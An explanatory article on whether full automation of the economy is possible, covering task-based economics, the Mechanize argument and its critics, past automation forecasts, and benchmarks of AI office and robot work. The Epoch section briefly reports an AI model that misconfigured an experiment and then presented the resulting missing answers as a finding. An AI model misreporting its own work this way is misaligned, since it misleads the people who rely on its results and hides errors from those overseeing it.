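# Whether the whole economy can be automated, and the case that it cannot

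## What full automation means and how to judge the claim

Full automation of the economy is a hypothetical state in which machines and computer programs do all the work that people now do for pay. Some AI developers and economists expect it to happen eventually. Others expect the cost of machines, a shortage of them, unsteady markets, a few tasks that are hard to automate, or customers' preferences to keep people working indefinitely. Part of the disagreement is over what "automation" means. It can mean that a machine is able to do a task, that a firm has bought the machine, or that someone has lost a job, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

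Economists who study automation start from the task, a single piece of work such as picking an item from a shelf or checking an invoice. A job is a bundle of tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians and manages staff (Autor and Thompson, *Beyond Job Displacement*). The US Department of Labor keeps a catalogue of jobs and their tasks called O\*NET. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in it, or 18 to 19 tasks per occupation on average. Automating a task means moving it from a person to a machine or program that does it without a person's effort, as when a program checks invoices with no clerk involved. A spreadsheet that helps a clerk check them faster does not automate the task, because the clerk is still doing it.

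A task is technically feasible for a machine if the machine can do it to the required standard at some cost, however high. It is economically feasible if a firm that has to pay for the machine would choose it over a person. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $30 an hour and checks 20 invoices an hour, or $1.50 per invoice. If a program can do the work equally well for $2 an invoice, automating it is technically feasible but not economically feasible. At 50 cents an invoice, it is both. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies this distinction even to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do every kind of work that people do. Such a system needs compute, the computing capacity available to run AI, measured in operations per second. Some work might require so much compute that it is cheaper to have people do it.

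Counting workers does not show how much their work matters, so we also need the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to people for work. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), which uses figures from the International Labour Organization, adds together employees' compensation and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their labour. Without the second item, the measure would leave out the work of a farmer who owns her land. Autor and Thompson put the share at roughly 60% of value added in industrialised countries. The American figure is lower, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series goes back to 1947, according to GDN Online, whose report on the Bureau's first estimate lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of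 the long decline, so a falling labour share does not by itself measure automation.

### Four claims under one name

People who speak of full automation may have any of these in mind:

1. Machines can do every task.
2. Machines can do every task more cheaply than people.
3. Nobody works for pay anywhere in the economy. This is strict full automation.
4. Machines do all the work that growth depends on, and wages are a negligible part of income, though some people still work. This is near-full automation.

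No claim on this list guarantees the next. A machine that can do a task may cost too much. A machine that is cheaper than a person may be in short supply, or customers may want a person anyway. Even careful surveys measure only one of these claims at a time. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The 2047 date is therefore a forecast of what machines could do and at what price, not of when paid work will end.

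The difference between strict and near-full automation is the easiest to miss, so this example illustrates it with an imaginary country that starts with a million workers. Over the following decades, machines take over its farms, factories, freight, power stations and laboratories. National income grows a hundredfold in constant prices, which takes about 48 years at 10% a year. Some people still work, in jobs such as musician, innkeeper and judge.

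| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| People in paid work | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Average pay | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Total pay | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| Labour share | 60% | 0.3% |

Strict full automation is false in this country because 400,000 people still work. Near-full automation is true because only $3 of every $1,000 of income goes to people for their labour, and growth continues without them. This result doesn't depend on the lost jobs, since the labour share would still be only 0.75% if all one million people had kept working at $75,000 each.

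In the invented country, average pay rises while total pay halves. Edhan and Hellman (2026) derive the same pattern from a model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. Total labour income shrinks because fewer jobs need a person, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Restrepo also finds that people can keep jobs and positive wages as the labour share falls towards zero. Whether the country's other 600,000 people live well depends on who owns the machines, because nearly all the income now goes to the owners.

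### Who holds which view

The plainest statement of the case for full automation comes from the founders of a San Francisco-style start-up with an unusually literal name.

In *Mechanize, Inc* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI systems, with "the full automation of the economy" as its goal. They measured their market by the pay of the people whose work the systems would do, around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Six months later, in *The future of AI is already written* (2025), the same three founders argued that a machine can in principle do any task and that competition will therefore eliminate virtually all human jobs. This conclusion is close to strict full automation, but the word "virtually" leaves it unclear how close.

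Economists who doubt that the whole economy can be automated give different reasons. Some point to cost. Li and colleagues argue that the last few points of accuracy are so expensive that firms will often automate part of a task and keep a person for the rest as a lasting arrangement. Others point to volatility, since a firm unsure of next year's orders may prefer workers it can lay off to a machine it cannot return. A third group points to weak links, which are tasks whose shortage limits total output however plentiful everything else is. Cheaper machines would answer the objection about cost but not the one about weak links, so the objections have to be judged separately. Some sceptics are also talking about a shorter period. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) places the economist Daron Acemoglu at the sceptical end of the profession for his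 2024 estimate that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That estimate concerns near-term adoption and is compatible with full automation in the more distant future.

Several economists fit neither camp. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. They plan for one future in which new kinds of expertise appear and another in which human labour loses its scarcity value. Restrepo is close to Mechanize in expecting machines to take over all the work that growth depends on, but he thinks people may keep some of the other work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that approaches full automation as time goes to infinity, provided that tasks are poor enough substitutes for one another. This result depends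 heavily on the assumption that data for every task keeps growing without bound.

### The tests, in order

Six questions separate "a machine could do this" from "nobody works for pay":

1. Can machines do the work to the required standard, on ordinary days as well as in a demonstration?
2. Is a machine cheaper than a person, once the firm has counted everything it must pay for?
3. Does the machine stay cheaper when demand moves? The answer depends on utilisation, the part of the time that an installed machine is in productive use, and on adjustment cost, which is what a firm pays beyond the purchase price to install, reconfigure or remove machines. A machine that stands idle half the time costs twice as much per item as the same machine in constant use, if its running costs are small.
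4. Can the economy build and pay for enough machines?
5. What do the last tasks in human hands do to the rest? Here the key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Below one, every input is essential.
6. Would anyone still hire people? They might, because customers want a human being, or because of comparative advantage: a producer has it in a task when doing that task means giving up less of other things than it would for anyone else, even if someone else does the task better.

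The order of the tests matters because a task that fails an early one never reaches the later ones. If no robot can carry soup, it doesn't matter whether diners would accept a robot waiter. Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 tasks. Machines can do 900 of them, are cheaper than people in 600 of those, and stay cheaper as demand rises and falls in 450. An estimate of how many machines the country needs should then be based on 450 tasks, not the 900 that are technically feasible. Of the 550 tasks that people still do, only 100 are beyond the machines' abilities. Automating the other 450 would take lower prices or steadier demand, and better AI alone would not be enough. All 550 matter for the question of weak links, which is about the whole economy rather than individual tasks.

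A failure need not be permanent. When a machine improves or its price drops, the task goes through the stages again from the beginning. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) similarly separates the stages of exposure to a technology, adoption of it, reassignment of tasks and change in employment.

Experts seem to disagree most about the later stages. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records to imagine rapid progress, with AI systems surpassing people in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and as reliable as people are today, so AI in this scenario would already meet much of what the tests of ability and cost require. Even then, the median economist expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, against 62% now. Views on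 how such capable systems would affect the economy explained more of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes than views on how fast AI would progress. A 55% participation rate would rule out strict full automation by 2050, but not necessarily near-full automation, because the rate doesn't measure workers' share of income.

### Two common misjudgements

Counting whole jobs instead of tasks leads to errors in both directions. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, one in five full-time American workers said that AI had taken over parts of their job. Wilkins reported this under the headline *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work for 20 Percent of Jobs*. If each of those workers had handed over two of 18 equally long tasks, AI would have taken over about 2% of the work, much less than the headline suggests.

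The opposite error is to treat an occupation as safe because some of it still needs a person. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job stays with a human as long as any of its core tasks requires one. If 100 people in an occupation each do 18 equally long tasks and machines take over 17 of them, the occupation survives, but six people could do the remaining work at unchanged output.

It also matters which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk over roughly four decades of computerisation. Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, whose wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and their wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. A single "risk of automation" score for clerks would have missed these differences. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026),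 which classifies 18,797 tasks in 124 countries, gives another reason to distrust such scores, because the same task is done under different conditions in different places.

Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when every task could be automated, and asked others a nearly equivalent question about every occupation. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues suspect that much of the gap of about 70 years comes from the wording, though they could not establish the cause.

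The second misjudgement is to treat a demonstration as adoption. A demonstration shows that a machine did a task under conditions somebody chose, so at most it passes the test of ability. Li and colleagues estimated that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate only about 11% of the pay attached to tasks exposed to computer vision, software that interprets images. The figure rises sharply if many firms share the cost of one system, so it depends on how firms buy AI as well as on the AI itself, and it covers only one kind of AI. A demonstration also doesn't show how long adoption will take. Researchers at Brookings point out in *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* that earlier technological revolutions showed up in economic data years or decades late, after businesses had reorganised around them. Because of this delay, slow adoption is poor evidence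 that a machine cannot do the work.

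## The argument that every job will be automated, and the record of such predictions

In October 2025, Barnett and colleagues set out the most complete recent argument for full automation. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where people can put barriers in the water's way but it still reaches the valley floor in the end. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

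1. A machine can, in principle, do any task.
2. A firm can add machines that work alone without hiring anyone, whereas every tool needs a person to use it.
3. In the long run, machines that work alone will therefore be more competitive than tools.
4. Nobody can keep out a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, because firms and nations that hold back fall behind.
5. So machines will end up doing virtually all jobs.

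They illustrate the difference between tools and independent machines with the example of cleaning a room. A cleaner who is given a vacuum, or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, still has to be in the room. If a humanoid robot can do the whole job, a manufacturer can build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once.

### From possible to cheaper

The claim that a machine could in principle do any task is about technical feasibility, not cost or date. The founders also say that independent machines will be more competitive, which is a claim about cost, and the example of the cleaning robot doesn't establish it. Suppose a hotel cleaner earns $24 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour, or $12 a room. With better equipment she cleans three, which lowers the labour cost to $8 a room, and the equipment adds $1, for a total of $9. A robot that costs $30,000 a year in all and cleans 3,000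 rooms works out at $10 a room, which is cheaper than the cleaner without the equipment but more expensive than the cleaner with it. A thousand such robots would clean three million rooms a year, still at $10 each, so copying the robot removes the shortage of cleaners but doesn't make a clean room any cheaper.

The founders could answer that machines get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, while wages in a growing economy tend to rise. If the robot's yearly cost falls to $21,000, a room costs $7 and the robot is cheaper than the worker. Software is an even better case for them, since the only cost of running another copy of a program is the compute. But machines have to become cheaper than workers in every job, even as the workers' own tools keep improving. The October essay gives no prices, so the argument can't go further without the cost tests.

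Barnett had supplied some of the missing economics earlier in 2025, in an article that his critic Luke Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*. Barnett considers AGI that can replace people in all work, including any new tasks the economy creates. If land, energy or some other essential input stays scarce, adding more AGI workers reduces how much one more worker, human or AGI, can add to output. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AGI, which is probably less than a person needs to live on. Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He was more cautious then than a few months later, when he and his co-founders used the word "inevitable".

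### What the history of invention supports

Barnett and colleagues rely mainly on simultaneous invention to argue that nobody could have steered technology in a different direction. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where the compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020 and the model followed two years later.

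This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. It is much weaker evidence about adoption, because people went on to use everything in the examples. Barnett and colleagues also list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations came up with independently. Drago has a good reply, which is that the Aztecs knew the wheel and put it on children's toys but didn't use it for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago rejects this because people can push a wheelbarrow, but on either account a society had a technology and left it unused.

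Nuclear power and human cloning look like counterexamples to the founders' view. The founders say the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at nearly the same cost. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The founders concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but they argue that it would take decades or even centuries to bring a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

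Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because whenever people hold a technology back, the founders can say that it must not have been decisive. This is only partly fair, since anyone can ask in advance whether a technology has close substitutes and how fast it pays off. But for AI, the answers don't clearly favour the founders. A worker with a good AI tool is a substitute for a machine that works alone. If the worker and tool do about as well at nearly the same cost, then by the founders' own account of nuclear power, a country could refuse the autonomous machine and lose little.

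### Whether people choose the direction

Drago's positive case rests on an analogy with renewable energy. For a long time it couldn't compete with fossil fuels, but governments subsidised it, investors funded it, and growing production lowered the price until it could. He expects something similar for AI that helps people with a task instead of replacing them. He argues that workers under threat will pay for tools that keep them employable, and that because they outnumber the companies automating their staff, the makers of such tools will learn faster. He acknowledges that this market will shrink once enough people have lost their incomes. Solar power is also an awkward comparison because it succeeded by becoming cheap, and a person with a tool may not remain cheaper than a machine. Both sides have commercial interests. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago co-founded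 Workshop Labs, which is working on AI models aligned to individual users.

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, disputes the idea that AI has one natural path. *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), his slides for a World Bank talk, lists what currently pushes AI towards automation. Tax systems subsidise capital more than labour. Technology firms make their money by selling software to large companies, which favours automation. Researchers have pursued machines smarter than people since Alan Turing's time. None of these is inevitable, and a government could change at least the taxes.

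He also has a technical reason to expect people to stay useful. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that a machine working alone has to be nearly flawless because nobody will catch its mistakes, while one that works with a person can be wrong fairly often and still be worth having. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor diagnose patients but can't do it alone. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One tells an untrained person what to do at each step, so the airline no longer needs to pay for skill. Another helps a trained mechanic with difficult faults, and a third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet. The argument about mistakes weakens as machines make fewer of them. The three economists allow for that by saying that the core tasks of teachers, health-care workers and craft workers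 are ill-suited to full automation "at least at present".

The economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan give a more practical version of the same view in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026). If programmers had never published their source code, they argue, AI companies would have had to train coding systems to produce finished programs that no human could read or amend, and such systems would have replaced programmers instead of helping them. Law and medicine are in roughly that position now, because few public records show how the work gets done step by step. Firms are recording those steps, mostly to automate the work, but the same records could train systems whose reasoning a lawyer or doctor can follow and correct.

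Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, objects that this might not protect jobs, because a technology's effect on employment depends on the economy around it. A machine that takes over part of a job can raise employment if the product gets so cheap that people buy far more of it. A tool that doubles each worker's output can halve the workforce if customers buy no more than before. Designers of AI therefore have less control over employment than Acemoglu and colleagues hope, although this doesn't make full automation inevitable.

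In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). Gans agrees that people choose what AI does, because somebody always picks the objective that a system learns to pursue, and the choices of people in AI labs affect everyone else through that objective. They disagree about the remedy. Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe domains and let democratic institutions decide its direction. Gans replies that confinement would have kept most present users from trying AI and would leave experiments to a few people. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, much as societies have learned to live with people and their distortions. Under his approach, people still direct AI, but mostly by responding to harms after they appear, and competition has a good deal of time to work in the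 way that Barnett and colleagues describe.

### Two centuries of predictions

Predictions that machines would end work are nearly as old as the factory. In 1833 the German-born inventor John Adolphus Etzler promised a paradise without labour within ten years, powered by wind, tides and sunlight. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the cotton mills, made a more cautious claim in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), writing that improvements in machinery always tend "to supersede human labour altogether, or to diminish its cost". He was right about particular trades, such as hand-loom weaving, which power looms eliminated within a generation. But employment in Britain's cotton mills grew from a little over 200,000 when he wrote to around 600,000 on the eve of the First World War. Acemoglu still sees the period as a warning, because real wages stagnated or fell for decades. He credits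 the improvement after the 1830s to political reform, labour organisation and a change in the direction of technology.

Charles Babbage made a narrower prediction in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). He described a French project to compute mathematical tables, in which a few mathematicians chose the formulas and 60 to 80 people, most of whom knew little beyond addition and subtraction, did the sums. He expected a calculating engine to replace the people doing the sums. Machines did replace such workers, but more than a century later. Babbage never finished his engine, and observatories, insurers and armies kept hiring human calculators until electronic computers arrived.

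Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. Writers often quote this sentence, usually without the next one, in which Simon says that people will keep a comparative advantage in work such as handling rough physical surroundings and dealing with customers face to face. He badly overestimated what machines would be able to do by 1985, but he was right that people would still have jobs. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count, the share of American adults who were working rose from 56% in 1965 to 60% in 1985, largely because many more women took paid jobs.

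Simon was writing during a national debate about automation. In March 1964 a committee whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. It warned that computers combined with automatic machines would give the country almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and it called for a guaranteed income. Congress set up a commission that year, which reported in 1966 that technology eliminated particular jobs but that total demand for goods and services determined how many people had work. Unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.8% in 1966. The commission's view held up better than the memorandum's, though a large tax cut and the war in Vietnam helped to lower unemployment.

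In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), the AI researcher Nils Nilsson expected AI to drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this, provided they could get an income some other way. Forty years later, about 60% of American adults had a job, almost exactly the same share as in 1984.

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave the best-known estimate, that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of AI researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to estimate the chance of automation for 702 occupations. They said they were estimating technical feasibility, but many newspapers left this out. The share of American adults in work rose slightly between 2013 and 2024, contrary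 to what the headlines suggested. The number of accountants also rose, although the model had given them a 94% chance of automation. The model gave graphic designers, whose work AI now partly does, a chance of only about 8%. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) repeated the exercise using the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and put the American figure at 9%.

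Why do such forecasts keep coming back? The historian Aaron Benanav argues in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) that they respond to something real, a shortage of good jobs, and get the cause wrong. The growth of employment in an industry is roughly the growth of its output minus the growth of its productivity. These are his figures for American manufacturing, in per cent a year:

| | 1950–1973 | 1974–2000 | 2001–2017 |
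|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of employment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Growth of productivity | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Growth of output | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

If machines had been displacing workers faster and faster, productivity growth would have risen, but it has barely changed. Output growth slowed instead, which Benanav attributes to too much factory capacity worldwide, and the workers moved into services, often on poor terms. He therefore expects jobs to be bad rather than to disappear.

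His figures are a strong objection to anyone who reads past factory closures as the start of full automation. They are less relevant to the future that Barnett and colleagues have in mind, because every machine in this record took over some tasks and left others that displaced workers could do. AGI by definition would not leave them such tasks. The record is a reason to distrust the dates that enthusiasts give, especially Simon's.

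### Forecasts that may have been too cautious

Simon's predicted date was far too early, but in recent years forecasters have more often had to move their dates earlier. Drago rejects the idea that full automation is inevitable, but writes that the time experts expect to wait for AGI has shrunk tenfold since 2020. Acemoglu estimates that early generative AI saved about 14.4% of costs across a range of tasks, and adds that the saving is probably larger now that AI agents have improved.

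A revised date is still a forecast, and someone can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about employment. But the revisions do weaken the use of Simon's prediction as evidence that AI always arrives late. Even Besiroglu and Erdil, founders of Mechanize, may have been too cautious. In a podcast that the blogger thezvi reviewed in *You Better Mechanize* (2025), they said they did not expect an AI able to do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. They argued that developers had increased the compute they used tenfold about ten times in a decade and had room for perhaps three more such increases, so breakthroughs would come less often. thezvi replies that developers are also quickly learning to get more out of the same compute.

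Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how economists and AI specialists remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the disagreement may come from their starting beliefs rather than their views of AI.

### Why researchers give two dates

The survey that Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers, is still the usual source for forecasts of when machines could do everything. The researchers gave even odds that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The 2022 survey, only a year earlier, had put those dates at 2060 and 2164. The forecasts for tasks and occupations differ less over how soon full automation might be possible than over how long it could take. The researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a gap of 10 years, compared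 with 69 years at even odds.

The order of the questions probably explains part of this. Researchers in the occupations group first gave dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a job that seemed hard to automate in mind when they reached the question about all occupations, while the tasks group answered a question about machines in general.

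Arithmetic may explain the rest. Suppose a researcher thinks that each of ten difficult occupations has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2050. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them will be is only 35%. If a single advance in AI would make all ten automatable, the chance stays at 90%. People tend towards the lower answer when they think job by job, and towards the higher one when they think of AI as a single thing. When the founders of Mechanize said that travel agents do much more than book flights, thezvi asked whether an AI's abilities at all those subtasks aren't highly correlated. Language models have improved at many kinds of desk work together, which favours the earlier date. Surgery and plumbing also require manual skill, and progress there could come separately. If opinion has kept moving as it did between 2022 and 2023, the same researchers would give earlier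 dates today.

### American employment in 2026

About 62% of American adults still have a job or are looking for one, and the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected start from that rate. The rate can miss displacement, because a clerk who loses her job to a program and looks for another is still counted in it.

Labour's share of income reached a record low in the second quarter. But Acemoglu and colleagues describe a substantial decline over the past 45 years, so much of the fall came before today's AI.

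## Whether machines can do the work reliably enough

A forecast of when machines will be able to do every task depends on what they can do now, which is hard to measure. A fair test of technical feasibility uses real tasks, including the awkward ones, in roughly the proportions found at work. It holds the results to a paying customer's standards for both quality and deadlines. It also counts the failures and the time people spend finding and fixing them, because two machines that fail equally often can need very different amounts of help. Suppose two programs each get five invoices in 100 wrong. One flags the five it couldn't read, and a clerk fixes them in two minutes each, or ten minutes in all. The other gives no warning, so the clerk has to check all 100 at a minute each before fixing the five, which takes 110 minutes in all.

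Showing that a machine is reliable also takes many trials. A machine that works 30 times in a row could still fail almost one time in ten. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Few published tests of AI or robots are that long.

### Desk work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to judging AI work as a customer would. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half had taken the professionals more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets each project's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. It passes if a reasonable client would accept its work as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026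 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, against about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

To see how much human work that would save, suppose a firm has 100 projects that would each take a freelancer ten hours, or 1,000 hours in all. It gives every project to the AI, pays someone to spend an hour checking each result, and has freelancers redo the failures from scratch. If the AI succeeds on 2.5% of the projects, the total is 1,075 human hours, 75 more than without the AI. If it succeeds on 41%, the total is 690 hours, a saving of 31%, though a person still has to check every project.

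Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the index physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Most of this work is probably harder for AI than the work they included. They also excluded back-end programming, which AI does well, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on a web page. The pass rate also gives a $10,000 project the same weight as a $200 one.

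METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a task can get before AI usually fails at it. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. These hours measure how long the tasks take skilled people, not how long the model works.

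Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 14 and a half hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of about one hour. If success kept rising at the same rate as tasks got shorter, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about nine seconds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the curve isn't regular enough for the nine-second figure to be reliable. The large drop in task length between 50% and 80% success doesn't depend on that extrapolation.

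The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

A bigger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the METR trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. By his reconstruction, the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. Some of the gap may come from real requests that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. METR has also begun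 to test work that requires judgement. When it had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Epoch AI tried AI on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. That mistake would be expensive for an employer, because the report looks finished and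 only someone who understands the experiment would catch it.

A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. These scores somewhat understate progress, because Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task that a model could usually do in one try, which made the test harder. The sample is also small and comes from one research organisation, whose staff both set the standard and do the grading.

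### Physical work

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts or take an intelligence test about as well as an adult, but couldn't see and move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. He explained it by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so good that we don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard because we are not very good at it. Another explanation is that there is less data on physical skills. People have written down an enormous amount of what they think, but almost nobody has recorded how hard to squeeze a tomato. The paradox has exceptions, since plenty of things are easy for both people and machines, or hard for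 both.

For decades engineers worked around the problem by making the workplace simpler. A welding robot follows one programmed path, and clamps hold each part in the same position. This works well unless a part arrives at an angle.

To build a vision-language-action model, developers start with a neural network that has learned from images and text what a mug is and what "put it on the shelf" means. They then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering, until it can turn a camera image and an instruction directly into movements of the arm and hand. One model can then attempt hundreds of tasks without anyone writing a program for each.

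Progress has been quick. Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, and success at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%. Success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to 52%, so the robot still failed about half the time.

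General-purpose language models can now also control robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and got a good painting after five rounds. That was a demonstration, but the robotics company XDOF ran something closer to a fair test, in which real two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done in 143 earlier attempts.

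These models' failures resemble Moravec's paradox. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four general-purpose models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one trial, the model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after the testers told it to hold the handles. The models' scores also fell when the testers added noise to the camera images or covered part of the lens, as dirt does in real workplaces.

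Specialised software doesn't always perform better, though. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When the model controlled the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of trials on the easier test.

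### What the 96% at Mercedes-Benz covers

The best-known result from a working factory is DeepMind's. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. The trials took place in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot worked without a person steering it, but it did only one task with one kind of part, and DeepMind did not disclose how many times the robot tried, how long it took or how fast the line was moving.

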